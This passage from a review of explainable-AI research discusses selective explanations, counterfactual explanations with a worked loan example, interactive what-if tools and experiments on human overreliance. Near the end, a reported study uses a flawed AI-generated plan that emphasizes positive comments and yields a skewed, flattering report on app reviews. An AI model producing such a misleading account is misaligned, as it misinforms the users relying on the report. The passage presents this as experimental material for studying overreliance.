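The apartment experiments hid the whole formula. A finer method keeps only the parts of an explanation that a person would consider relevant. Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Selective Explanations* with an AI that classified movie reviews as positive or negative. The AI highlighted the ten words that most influenced its decision. A second, much simpler model predicted which of these a person would find relevant, and the display grayed out the rest.

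The first study had 118 participants in three groups. One saw the ordinary highlights. The other two first worked through ten sample reviews, either writing down the words that mattered to them or criticizing the AI's highlights, and then saw explanations tailored to their answers. Both of these groups found the AI more useful than the first group did, but neither made significantly better decisions. They also found the task more mentally demanding, probably because of the extra work at the start.

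For the second study, Lai and colleagues built one filter from the majority opinion of the people who had criticized the highlights in the first study, so the 161 new participants didn't have to do this work. The results below are for the roughly 80 participants who each judged a random selection of reviews. The AI was wrong on exactly half of these reviews, which makes it possible to calculate underreliance from the published averages.

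| | Ordinary highlights | Irrelevant words grayed out |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | 44.4% | 31.5% |
| Underreliance (calculated) | 6.4% | 4.9% |
| Correct decisions | 74.6% | 81.8% |

Overreliance fell without a rise in underreliance, a rare result in this literature. The gain in accuracy would be smaller in normal use, where the AI is right about 85% of the time. If people overrelied and underrelied at the same rates as in the study, accuracy would rise from about 88% to 91%.

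The result also depended on which reviews people saw. The other participants in the second study all judged the same 20 reviews used in the first, and the filter didn't help them; if anything, they did slightly worse with it. Lai and colleagues attribute this to an unlucky selection, since two of the 20 reviews had accounted for many of the mistakes in the first study. Giving each person a random selection is the better test, but it means that only one comparison was clearly positive.

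There is little sign that the filter worked by making people think harder. In the second study, participants who saw grayed-out words took about as long as the others and reported a similar workload. But the filter did change the balance of the evidence. On reviews that the AI got wrong, it raised the share of highlighted words that pointed to the right answer from 35.9% to 43.5%. The filter drew on other people's judgment about which words matter, so graying out words in effect gave participants new information in the form of a second opinion.

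Filters can also remove evidence by mistake. In the first study, the people who had to write down relevant words came up with only 11 on average, and most of their top choices were words of praise. Those who criticized the AI's highlights came up with about 52. The filters built from the shorter lists often grayed out "best" and "like", which are relevant to whether a review is positive.

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) describes a similar problem with software that explains its actions in terms of beliefs and goals. It compared full explanations with contrastive ones, which include only the reasons for choosing an action over a particular alternative. In one scenario, the software had to explain flipping a pancake with a spatula, and the alternative was tossing it. The contrastive explanation left out that the pancake was ready to be flipped, because that was true for both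 options. It would not have helped someone who wanted to know why the pancake was being flipped at all.

The shorter explanations nevertheless led to more trust in the software, which was trustworthy, while full explanations led to less trust than no explanation. The researchers suggest that the full explanations may have been too long or complex. These findings are about trust, though, and more trust is useful only when the system deserves it.

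A more serious problem arises when the AI has used bad reasons. In one of Lai and colleagues' examples, the AI called a positive review negative, and the words it had counted as negative included "this" and "to". These words are irrelevant to whether the reviewer liked the movie, but they are strong evidence that the AI has gone wrong. The designers grayed them out, so readers could still see them and could take the gray as a sign of poor reasoning. Removing them entirely would have made the explanation look more sensible than the AI's decision was.

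Lai and colleagues recognize this conflict between being selective and being faithful to the model. They suggest that people looking for faults in a model may need the opposite filter, one that emphasizes surprising words.

### What people understand when they see less

Ten years before the movie experiment, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues described this conflict in terms borrowed from logic in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013). They call an explanation sound to the extent that each part of it is true of the system, and complete to the extent that it covers the whole system. Leaving out half of a route makes an explanation less complete, but what remains can be fully sound. Replacing a complicated calculation with a simple rule makes an explanation less sound.

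The researchers gave 17 people up to eight song recommendations, with explanations on paper. The recommender chose songs by combining 100 decision trees, each a series of tests on features such as tempo. The soundest explanations showed some of the actual trees, and the least sound replaced them all with a test on a single feature. The more complete explanations showed the system's level of certainty and more of the listeners with similar tastes whose choices it had used. The most complete also included a diagram of the whole process.

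People with the soundest and most complete explanations got three of the four highest scores for understanding. Most of the group with medium soundness and completeness scored near the bottom, although the researchers had expected that level to work best. Very unsound explanations were more mentally demanding and made people lose trust in them.

Each group had about four people. The scoring also favored long explanations, because participants earned points for correct statements about the system and lost them for incorrect ones, and those who had read more could repeat more. Participants didn't have to accept or reject a recommendation that might be wrong, so the study can't show how completeness affects overreliance.

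A larger recent study supports the same conclusion. Zou and Borst (2025), in *Algorithmic transparency in path planning*, showed 40 non-experts how route-finding software works, at six levels of detail. More detail generally made their understanding more correct and more confident. But some levels confused people, especially when the software searched in a way they didn't expect.

People who understand how software works don't necessarily catch its mistakes. In the apartment experiments, people who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's output but worse at correcting its mistakes. We therefore can't conclude that fuller explanations improve decisions just because they improve understanding, but we can conclude that hiding information can reduce understanding.

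Hiding part of an explanation can also lead people to fill the gap with something false. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, warn that users can infer incorrect information that an explanation never stated. Suppose Nadia, the loan officer, sees an accurate but shortened explanation that mentions only Ahmed's income and debts. She might wrongly conclude that his four active loans played no part in the rejection. Xuan and colleagues propose pairing explanations so that one compensates for the shortcomings of the other.

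### Hiding detail until someone wants it

Designers can avoid part of this problem by hiding detail only temporarily. In progressive disclosure, people first see a summary and then open further layers. Zou and Borst cite several researchers, including Springer and Whittaker (2020), who recommend organizing information in levels and providing it on demand so that it doesn't overwhelm people. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's formula until the user asks for it. The more recent *Formalizing explanation design through interaction patterns in human-AI decision support* proposes reusable patterns for the order in which explanations appear. Some of these patterns use progressive disclosure, and others use cognitive forcing.

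*How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026) tested the idea on a tool that recommends real estate. Participants saw a brief or detailed explanation of the tool's training data, either all at once or in steps. They then wrote a critique of the system, which the researcher assessed for accuracy, specificity and whether it identified problems with the data.

People who received the detailed explanation in steps produced the best critiques, and they reported about as much mental effort as people who read only a summary. The detailed explanation wasn't consistently better than a summary when it appeared all at once, and breaking a summary into steps made little difference. One participant liked being able to "just keep going deeper when I wanted to".

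The study had only 32 participants in four groups, so these differences need to be replicated before designers rely on them. The comparison is still useful because the two detailed versions contained the same information. If the result holds, overload depends partly on how much information people see at once, and designers can reduce it without permanently withholding anything. Participants preferred the summaries, which were comfortable to read but didn't lead to better critiques, so designers who follow users' preferences could show too little.

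Writing a critique also gives people a reason to open every layer, but a busy loan officer may have no such reason. Warren and colleagues found that people were less likely to open all the available documents when an explanation was already on the screen. A summary could have the same effect. If the outdated loan limit is two clicks below the summary, Nadia will find it only if she already suspects that something is wrong. A fact that could overturn the recommendation therefore belongs in the first layer.

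## How do interactive counterfactual explanations work?

Interactive counterfactual explanations let people choose what to ask about an AI's output by changing details of a case and seeing how the output changes. They build on simpler, static counterfactual explanations, which state what would have to differ in a case for the output to change. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan to someone earning £30,000 and explains that it would have approved the loan at an income of £45,000.

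Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactual explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time. These explanations can do this without revealing the model's inner workings, because they describe only how the output depends on facts about the case.

A counterfactual describes how the model behaves, so it can be correct even when the model is wrong about the world and makes a bad decision. Wachter and colleagues imagine an observer who thinks a person is trustworthy because that person is a Capricorn. The observer would trust the same person less with a different star sign, so that counterfactual is true, although star signs have nothing to do with trustworthiness.

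### Searching for the smallest change

Almost any lender would approve a millionaire with no debts, but telling an applicant so explains very little. A useful counterfactual stays close to the applicant's actual situation. Wachter and colleagues find one by reversing the usual training process. Training adjusts a model's internal weights until its outputs fit the data. Their search leaves the weights alone and adjusts the case, looking for the changed case *x*′ that makes this total as small as possible:

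λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

- *x* is the original case, and *x*′ is the changed one.
- *f*(*x*′) is the model's output for the changed case, and *y*′ is the desired output. The squared difference between them is zero when the changed case gets exactly the desired output.
- *d*(*x*, *x*′) is the distance between the two cases, which keeps the change small.
- λ sets how heavily a missed target counts against a short distance. The search repeats with larger and larger values of λ until the output is close enough to the target.

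The distance needs a common scale, because one more loan is not comparable to one more pound of income. Wachter and colleagues divide the size of the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, which is the median gap between people's values and the middle value, and add up the results. A change counts for less if the feature varies widely between people. Adding the changes without squaring them tends to leave most features untouched, which makes the explanation easier to read.

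The researchers tried several distances on a model that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. The data recorded race as 0 or 1, but with ordinary squared distances, the search changed it to meaningless values such as 0.3. The researchers then allowed only 0 and 1 for race and switched to the scaled distance. The search now changed only the exam score for white students, but for Black students it also changed their race to white.

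This exposed the model's bias, but only to some of the people it affected. A white student who read "if your exam score had been 34" could have concluded that race played no part. Wachter and colleagues warn against that inference because a counterfactual describes only some of the facts a decision depends on.

### A loan application, worked through

Suppose a lender gives each applicant a score:

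score = 2 × income (in units of 10,000) − 3 × number of open loans

The lender approves anyone who scores zero or more. An applicant with an income of 40,000 and four open loans scores 8 − 12 = −4, so the application is rejected. The table shows some possible changes. The distances assume a median absolute deviation of 10,000 for income and one for loans.

| Change | Score | Decision | Distance |
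|---|---|---|---|
| None | −4 | Reject | 0 |
| Three loans | −1 | Reject | 1 |
| Two loans | 2 | Approve | 2 |
| Income of 60,000 | 0 | Approve | 2 |
| Three loans and income of 45,000 | 0 | Approve | 1.5 |

The last row shows the closest change that succeeds, and the search gets nearer to it as λ increases. When λ is 0.1, the penalty for missing the target is so small that the best total comes from closing one loan, which still leads to rejection. When λ is 1, the search closes one loan and adds 3,750 to the applicant's income. When λ is 10, it adds 4,875, which is nearly the 5,000 required.

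The result also depends on how much other people's incomes vary. If the median absolute deviation were twice as large, at 20,000, raising income to 60,000 would have a distance of only 1 and would become the closest successful change. The applicant would then receive a different explanation even though the lender's rule was the same.

The squared difference suits a numerical target better than a yes-or-no decision. It penalizes closing two loans because the resulting score of 2 overshoots zero, even though overshooting doesn't harm the applicant. Some later tools use a simpler penalty, such as the one in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, 2026), which adds 100 to the total if the decision stays the same and nothing if it changes.

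Suppose the lender tells the applicant only that it would have approved the application with two open loans. The applicant learns that the number of open loans matters. But the explanation doesn't mention income, so the applicant may close two loans when closing one and earning slightly more would have been enough.

An applicant with four open loans can learn more by trying out changes than from a single counterfactual. At their current income, they would still be rejected with three loans but approved with two. If they kept all four, an income of 50,000 would be too low, but 60,000 would be enough. With three loans, 45,000 would be enough. Comparing the last two results shows that each open loan requires another 15,000 of income, a trade-off that no single counterfactual reveals. If the tool also displays the score, the applicant can work this out from just two changes, since closing a loan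 adds 3 points and earning 10,000 more adds 2.

The applicant still can't tell whether the rule is a good one, just as Nadia could not have learned from trying out changes that her bank's loan limit was out of date.

### Which changes are worth suggesting

The closest change may be useless to the person who receives it, so researchers have added other requirements. In *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, Beretta (2026) treats these as penalties added to the distance. Breaking an absolute requirement carries an infinite penalty, so the search never breaks one.

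- *Few changes*: the explanation should alter one or two features rather than many.
- *Plausibility*: the changed case should resemble real ones, so it should not give someone in an entry-level job a salary of a million.
- *Feasibility*: it should change only what the person can change, which rules out race and date of birth.
- *Diversity*: if there are several counterfactuals, they should offer meaningfully different options.
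- *Robustness*: the change should still work if the model or the person's situation turns out to be slightly different.

These demands can conflict. In the loan example, the closest successful change alters two features, but a lender that wants few changes would suggest altering only one, by closing two loans or earning 60,000. A lender that wants diversity would show all three options. Wachter and colleagues get a varied set by starting the search from several random points and keeping the different answers.

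Even with these additions, distance is a poor measure of effort. Beretta points out that earning $700 more a month is much easier for someone on $8,000 a month than for someone on $1,200, but an ordinary distance is the same for both raises. It is also the same whether a change improves or worsens someone's situation. Features often change together, too. Someone who moves to a better job may get a higher salary with no further effort, but a distance that treats features as independent counts the new job and the higher salary separately.

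In a pilot study with 20 online workers, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found that people preferred the counterfactuals chosen by distance in only 64% of cases. After a second study, in which 41 people faced realistic credit applications, the researchers built a model of how people choose between counterfactuals, which predicted their preferences 84% of the time.

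Another solution is to make the explanation interactive, because applicants usually know better than the lender which changes they could make. Beretta and colleagues built the Feature Space Navigator, a tool in which people edit the features of a case directly. It has no built-in rules about which changes are feasible and leaves that judgment to the user.

### Ways to interact

*Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of what-if question. In sensitivity analysis, people change the inputs and see what happens to the outcome, as when an applicant edits the number of loans. In goal seeking, they start with the outcome they want and look for inputs that would produce it, as in the search for a counterfactual.

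Ehsan and Riedl had editing in mind when they suggested letting students explore what-if scenarios with a robot. Editing works best as a series of connected steps, like the comparison that revealed the value of each loan. But *PRAXA* (2025) analyzed 141 publications on what-if analysis and concluded that most existing systems support only single steps, although their users reason in several. A tool that kept earlier attempts on the screen would make them easier to compare.

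In a second form of interaction, the system still searches for counterfactuals, but the user controls which features it may change. Kölmel and colleagues gave people a slider for each feature, which they could use to make the feature more or less likely to change or to exclude it. An applicant who can't earn more could exclude income and see only options that involve closing loans.

The interface can also ask for a prediction. Before showing the result for three loans, it might ask the applicant whether the lender would approve. An applicant who wrongly expects approval then learns that they have misunderstood the rule. This is a kind of cognitive forcing, because the user must commit to an answer. Editing doesn't require this, since a user can move a slider back and forth without forming an expectation.

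Finally, people can ask a chatbot questions. *Explainability Assistant* (2026) gave participants similar tasks with a conventional dashboard and with a conversational assistant, both of which explained predictions of energy consumption. In one task, participants had to find out how a prediction would change if the indoor temperature were 20 degrees. They had to find the right control on the dashboard but could ask the assistant directly. A chatbot can also respond when someone objects that a suggested change is impractical.

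### Feeding aliens

A computer game provides some of the clearest evidence that counterfactuals can teach people how a system behaves. In *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) asked players to run a zoo for aliens. In each of 12 rounds, players fed the aliens up to six leaves from each of five plants, and a model then determined whether the group grew or shrank. In the simpler version, more leaves of plant 2 helped the group grow, up to five leaves, but only if the meal also contained one or two leaves of plant 4. A harder version also required at least four leaves of plant 5. Players weren't told these rules, and because the aliens were fictional, they had no prior knowledge to rely on.

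After every second round, players saw their last two choices and the results. Half of them also saw counterfactuals, similar meals that would have worked better. Each version of the game had 45 players. In the harder version, nobody without counterfactuals had raised the number of aliens above the minimum of two by the last round. Players with counterfactuals improved steadily and were better at identifying which plants mattered.

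A follow-up with 161 people asked whether it matters if the alternative is better or worse than what the player did. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2023), in *For Better or Worse*, compared four groups:

| Players saw | Result in the game | Plants correctly classified (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Two better choices | Best of the four groups | 6.6 |
| One better and one worse choice | Second best | 6.0 |
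| Two worse choices | No clear gain over no counterfactuals | 5.2 |
| No counterfactuals | Little improvement | 6.7 |

Kuhl and colleagues suggest that better alternatives make people more motivated because they suit the goal of improving. A simpler possibility is that a player can copy a better meal in the next round, but can only learn what to avoid from a worse one. This would also explain why the mixed group came second, since it saw half as many better meals.

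Players could produce more aliens by copying, without understanding much. The classification scores suggest that players shown better alternatives did learn something, because they scored clearly higher than players shown worse ones. They did not score higher than players shown no counterfactuals, but that comparison is unreliable. The analysis left out the many players in the no-counterfactual group who said they didn't know which plants mattered, so those who remained were probably the best informed.

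Players did not notice the benefit. All four groups, including the one that received no counterfactuals, rated the feedback similarly for clarity and usefulness. Kuhl told AIhub in *Counterfactuals in explainable AI* (2023) that this was one of the study's surprises. Asking users which explanation they liked would therefore not have identified the most effective one.

Requiring counterfactuals to be plausible can also hinder learning, even though the requirement seems sensible. In another experiment with the alien game, *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022) found that people learned more from the closest counterfactuals than from plausible ones. The result may differ in familiar settings, where an implausible example could confuse people or make them distrust the system.

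### Does more control lead to more understanding?

The first alien experiments compared people who had counterfactuals with people who had none, so they show the value of the information but not whether people learn more by controlling it. Kölmel and colleagues argue that many studies of interactive explanations mix up these two effects, because the interactive version also contains more information.

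A laboratory experiment with 64 students in Karlsruhe, Germany, was designed to separate them. The students studied a model that made a yes-or-no prediction from five features, labelled only A to E. Three of the features affected the result and two did not. For 30 minutes, the students could select any of ten cases and request sets of ten counterfactuals as often as they liked. Sliders determined which features were likely to change, and the groups differed only in how the sliders were set. They stayed neutral in one group, the system set them at random in another, and the students set them in the third.

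| | Fixed | Set at random | Set by the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases selected plus sets requested | 63 | 99 | 124 |
| Seconds per case | 65 | 114 | 52 |
| Test of understanding (out of 10) | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Self-rated understanding (out of 7) | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |

Students who controlled the sliders explored about twice as much as those with fixed settings, but they understood the model no better, were no more satisfied with the explanations, and reported the most frustration. They excluded features about a third of the time, which Kölmel and colleagues interpret as an attempt to make the task manageable. Some of their effort probably went into operating the sliders instead of studying the model.

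Students in the fixed group felt they understood the model best, although their test scores were about the same as the others'. Kölmel and colleagues compare this to the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand a complex system better than they do. If control over the sliders weakens that illusion, it could help prompt reflection even without improving test scores. The experiment can't confirm this, since the other students may have rated their understanding lower only because they were frustrated.

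With about 21 students per group and high scores in all three groups, the test could have missed a modest benefit. It also examined only one form of interaction. Students could influence the search for counterfactuals, but they couldn't enter their own case, as the loan applicant did, and didn't have to predict an output before seeing it. Earlier results on interactivity were mixed. Kölmel and colleagues cite one study of a student-admissions model in which interactive explanations improved understanding but took more time, and another about insurance in which they raised satisfaction but didn't improve understanding.

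### Asking a chatbot

A chatbot could spare users from working the controls. In *Show Me How*, Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert (2025) built one for people who want to lower their risk of heart disease. A neural network predicts a patient's risk, and a standard program searches for counterfactuals that change only things the patient could influence, such as weight. A large language model turns the results into advice and answers follow-up questions. Users can also adjust the patient's values on a chart and see how the predicted risk changes.

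The language model is supposed to catch suggestions that meet the search's criteria but wouldn't make sense to a doctor. Bhattacharya and colleagues mention two examples from diabetes prediction, where a search might suggest intensive running for an 80-year-old with a heart condition, or less exercise for an overweight young patient. Their design guidelines recommend fixed rules to block such advice and a second check by a language model.

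In a user study, 34 people with no technical knowledge of AI used the chatbot. Twenty-eight correctly identified the main reason for a patient's risk, 32 found ways to reduce it, and 30 worked out the effect of a specific change, such as drinking less alcohol. Each task took two or three minutes. The results show that people could use the system, but without a comparison group given ordinary counterfactuals, we can't tell whether the chatbot helped.

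The 20 participants who had used chatbots before scored about 19% higher on the tasks than the 14 who had little or no experience with them. They also asked more follow-up questions, and 65% of them used the charts to check the chatbot's advice, compared with 29% of the novices. Novices often just thanked the chatbot. One trusted it because "I did not notice anything that could lead me to mistrust it".

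So a conversation lets people explore but doesn't make them. Novices could treat the chatbot as another source of recommendations, the habit interactive explanations are supposed to break. Bhattacharya and colleagues see signs of overreliance in this behavior, though they did not measure it.

The chatbot's fluency could also mislead people. Its designers instructed it to give causal reasons for its advice, but the neural network that predicts risk learned correlations from patient records. A counterfactual can show that losing weight would lower a patient's predicted risk, but medical knowledge is needed to judge whether it would lower their actual risk.

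### When the obvious reading is wrong

People can also misread what a counterfactual implies about the model itself. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, describe a 32-year-old who earns $50,000, has $4,000 in the bank and fails to get a loan. The bank tells her to increase her balance to $14,000. She plans to raise her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34. Her plan depends on two assumptions, and people may make a third about other applicants:

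- *More is at least as good.* A balance above $14,000, or a higher income, will not lead to another rejection.
- *The target is stable.* The new balance will still be enough when she is two years older and her income has changed.
- *Similar people would get similar advice.* Someone of about her age, with about her income and savings, could also get a loan by saving another $10,000.

None of these assumptions follows from the counterfactual, which only guarantees approval for someone exactly like her with exactly $14,000. Whether they hold depends on the decision boundary, the line between the cases a model approves and those it rejects. When the boundary is smooth and simple, the assumptions are often safe. But many lenders could use a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees and can have a jagged boundary with isolated pockets of approval. Günther and colleagues illustrate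 a case in which working more hours gets an applicant approved, but working even more hours leads to rejection.

If a counterfactual is unstable around both the target and the original case, it provably gives no reliable information about the model's general behavior. It may still be correct, but only for a single point. Knowing that increasing one feature never makes the outcome worse doesn't solve the problem by itself.

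The earlier lender example shows what stability adds. An applicant with four loans who raises their income to exactly 60,000 scores zero, so any pay cut or new loan would lead to another rejection. The search tends to produce such fragile results because it looks for the smallest change and so stops at the boundary. Reducing the loans to two instead gives a score of 2, which leaves some margin. That change works as long as the applicant's income stays at or above 30,000, and would also work for anyone else with four loans and an income between 30,000 and 60,000.

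Günther and colleagues propose that lenders provide this information on an explanation card. Their sample card, based on German credit data, advises an applicant to open a savings account and save 100 marks. It adds that the advice holds for any larger amount as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account. Housing and other credit make no difference, but a new job or another dependent might. If the advice holds only within a tiny range, the card shows that too, so the applicant knows not to rely on it.

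Trying out changes solves part of the same problem. The 32-year-old could enter her whole plan, including her future age and income, and see whether the bank would approve it. She could not check every variation, since even five features with ten possible values each produce 100,000 combinations. After a few successful attempts, she might become more confident in a pattern that fails for combinations she hasn't tried. The bank can analyze the model directly, so it can better determine which other cases a result applies to.

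The case for the cards rests on proofs and examples, but a related experiment suggests that the cards may not teach people how a model works. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) had 236 people estimate house prices with help from an AI. One group saw ordinary counterfactuals with a single value for each feature, another saw counterfactuals with ranges of values, a third saw feature importance, and a fourth saw no explanation. The ranges helped people estimate prices while the AI's prediction was visible. But when participants then had to guess, without help, what the AI would predict for new houses, none of the groups that had seen explanations did better than the group that hadn't. However, participants had only read the explanations and had never practiced predicting the AI's output with feedback.

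## Do what-if questions and contrasting explanations improve decisions?

Someone can know exactly how an AI would respond to a different case without knowing whether it is right about this one. The idea that what-if thinking also improves decisions comes from psychology. People who have formed a view tend to look for evidence that supports it, and imagining alternatives is supposed to make them look for evidence against it.

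### Considering the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the Opposite*, gave students who supported or opposed the death penalty two studies to read, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other that it doesn't. People in this situation usually find fault with the study they dislike and end up more convinced of their original view. The students avoided this when they were asked whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had produced the opposite result, but not when they were given only a general instruction to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

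Galinsky and Moskowitz (2000), in *Counterfactuals as Behavioral Primes*, tried a less direct method. Participants read a story about a woman at a concert who changes seats before a prize draw, which prompts readers to think the draw could easily have gone differently for her. In a later, unrelated task about someone's personality, they were less inclined to ask only questions that would confirm the hypothesis they were testing. Kray and Galinsky (2003), in *The Debiasing Effect of Counterfactual Mind-Sets*, extended this approach to groups deciding whether to enter a car race, a case modelled on the space shuttle *Challenger* launch. Groups primed with a what-if story looked for more disconfirming information and more often made the right choice.

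The story experiments rely on priming, in which one task affects behavior in another, and many priming results from those years later failed to replicate. Asking people for more alternatives can also backfire. In *When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002), people listed either two or ten ways a past event could have ended differently. Those asked for ten struggled and became more convinced that the actual outcome had been likely all along.

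Considering the opposite also differs from reading a counterfactual explanation. To consider the opposite, Nadia, the loan officer, would suppose that the AI is wrong to reject Ahmed and ask what could explain its mistake. From a counterfactual explanation, she would learn that the AI would have approved Ahmed if he had three active loans instead of four. This changes a fact about Ahmed but leaves the AI's rule in place. Nadia might question the rule, but she might just as easily accept the fourth loan as a good reason for the rejection.

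### Counterfactuals beside a recommendation

Lee and Chew (2023), in *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, expected counterfactuals to make people review an AI's output more critically. They recruited seven therapists, who averaged almost 13 years' experience in stroke rehabilitation, and ten students with none. Participants watched videos of stroke patients raising a hand to the mouth as if to drink. They rated the range of movement and whether the patient compensated with other joints, for example by leaning back. They then saw the AI's score and could change their own.

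Everyone used two versions of the system. One showed the three features that most influenced the AI's score, on a chart comparing the patient's affected and unaffected sides. The other added a few lines of text about what would have changed the score. For one patient, the AI would have lowered its score from 2 (full range) to 0 (limited range) if two measurements of the shoulder and elbow had been smaller. In each version, the AI was right about three cases and wrong about five.

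Lee and Chew report that counterfactuals reduced overreliance by 21%. That figure is the net fall in wrong decisions of both kinds, 29 out of 136. Their counts also allow a calculation of each kind separately:

| Change when counterfactuals were added | Therapists | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI scores accepted | 11 fewer of 35 (−31 points) | 28 fewer of 50 (−56 points) |
| Right AI scores rejected | 6 more of 21 (+29 points) | 4 more of 30 (+13 points) |
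| Net gain in right decisions | 5 of 56 | 24 of 80 |

For both groups together, overreliance fell by 46 percentage points and underreliance rose by 20. These changes improved decisions overall because the AI was wrong most of the time. With an AI that is right in 80% of cases, the same changes would lower the share of right decisions by about 6 points. They would break even with an AI that is right in 70% of cases.

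The therapists became almost equally reluctant to accept right and wrong scores, which suggests that they trusted the system less overall and did not get better at spotting its errors. The laypeople became more selective. With so few participants, this difference could easily be due to chance.

These counts also overstate the benefit because they include every rejection of a wrong score as a right decision, even though the person could then have chosen another wrong score. Seeing a wrong AI score lowered laypeople's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100, by 18 points with the chart alone and 14 with counterfactuals. Therapists' F1 scores fell by 8.6 and 2.8 points, respectively. Counterfactuals reduced these losses, but both groups would still have done better on these cases without the AI.

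Trust in the AI fell from 74 out of 100 to 45 when counterfactuals were present. Lee and Chew point out that 45 was closer to the AI's 37.5% accuracy on the cases shown. But they had deliberately chosen mostly cases that the AI got wrong, and the model did far better in testing, so a trust score of 45 might be too low for everyday use.

The cause of the effect is also unclear. The second version added a paragraph of numbers to the first. Participants took 75 seconds per case with it, instead of 57. They found it more frustrating and less useful, but split evenly on which version they preferred. The counterfactuals may have made them think about how the AI reached its score, but a confusing paragraph about anything else might also have lowered their trust and led them to reject more scores.

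In other experiments, counterfactuals have made people follow the AI more. In the house-price experiment by Röber and colleagues, counterfactuals with ranges of values increased reliance compared with no explanation, while single-value ones made no significant difference. The effect disappeared when the researchers hid important features of the houses, and all the groups then followed the AI in most cases. In Cau's loan experiment, participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than other explanations, but made more accurate decisions with them and relied on the AI more when it was right.

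A counterfactual can therefore reassure people or raise doubts, probably depending on whether the change it describes makes sense to them. A buyer who reads that a house would be worth more with another bathroom learns that the AI counts bathrooms toward a house's price, as people do. A therapist who reads that a patient would score lower with slightly less movement in the shoulder may find this odd or not know how to interpret it.

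### Trying out changes to a case

Perhaps people need to choose the changes themselves. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) tested this on a much larger scale, with 1,296 online workers for each of three tasks. The tasks were to predict whether a defendant released before trial would be arrested again or fail to appear in court, to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and to guess someone's profession from a short biography.

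The static version showed the AI's prediction and colored the features or words that mattered most. The interactive version added a what-if console where participants could make a defendant older, remove a previous arrest or delete a word from a biography, and see whether the prediction changed. The console also listed each feature's weight.

Half of the test cases were of a kind missing from the AI's training data, such as defendants under about 25. The AI did worse on these, so they gave people a better chance to contribute something:

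| Accuracy without help from each other | Familiar cases: people | Familiar cases: AI | Unfamiliar cases: people | Unfamiliar cases: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial violations | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Professions | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

The what-if console did not improve accuracy over the static version in any task, on familiar or unfamiliar cases, and it did not reduce overreliance. In the pretrial task, people who had the console throughout had the highest overreliance of any group, though not significantly higher than people with static explanations. Each condition had 216 participants, enough to detect fairly small effects, so this result is harder to attribute to chance than most null findings in this field.

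Participants nevertheless found the AI's help more useful with the console in both tasks about defendants. Those who used the console took about 12 minutes, compared with 7 for the others.

To find an explanation, Liu and colleagues examined what participants said had influenced them. In the pretrial task, people with the console mentioned age and type of offense more often and previous convictions less often, although convictions predicted the outcome better. In the reoffending task, they mentioned race and sex more often. The researchers suggest that exploring the model may reinforce existing biases. These comparisons were exploratory. Race also helped predict reoffending in that dataset, so some participants may simply have learned what the model was doing.

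A simpler reason is that the console showed how the model worked but didn't help participants verify its predictions. Someone who lowers a defendant's age and sees the prediction change still doesn't know whether the defendant will return to court.

Many people may also not know which changes to try. In a pilot with 15 participants, some ignored the console unless prompted, and others played with it at length. "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do," one participant said. Before the main experiment, Liu and colleagues added a video showing how to use the console and a reminder to use it, but the console still didn't help.

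### Questions about an AI's plan

A system can instead pose the question itself. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) did this with AI-generated plans, the lists of steps that many AI tools now show before or alongside their work. A plan lets users check whether the AI has understood the request, but they may accept it as uncritically as any other output.

The experiment had 214 participants, who each reviewed a plan and draft for five writing tasks. Two of the plans were sound, and the other three each contained one error that carried over into the draft. In one task, the AI had to report on user reviews of a productivity app, many of which complained about unreliable syncing and vanishing reminders. The fifth step of its plan was to emphasize the positive comments, and the draft described "a largely positive user experience". Of the other two flawed plans, one left out a necessary step and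 the other included irrelevant steps.

Participants first rated how ready the work was to use. They then went through one of four procedures:

- *Assumptions*: they picked at least one step and said what the AI must have assumed in proposing it. They could choose from answers written by an AI, one of them a distractor, or write their own.
- *What-if*: they chose the most critical step in the plan and wrote what would happen if it failed or changed.
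- *Both*: they answered the assumption questions and then the what-if questions.
- *Neither*: they clicked a button to proceed.

Finally, they rated the work again and wrote feedback on it. The researchers counted overreliance when the feedback accepted a flawed plan or draft, and underreliance when it rejected a sound one. The published results give the order of the groups more clearly than the rates themselves:

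| | Neither | Assumptions | What-if | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 60 | 45 | 50 | 59 |
| Overreliance | In between | Lowest | Highest | In between |
| Underreliance | Highest | Lowest | Second highest | Second lowest |
| Accuracy of feedback | Third | Best | Worst | Second |
| Adjusted accuracy, as published | 52% | 33% | 58% | 42% |
| Adjusted accuracy, if the coding was reversed | 48% | 67% | 42% | 58% |

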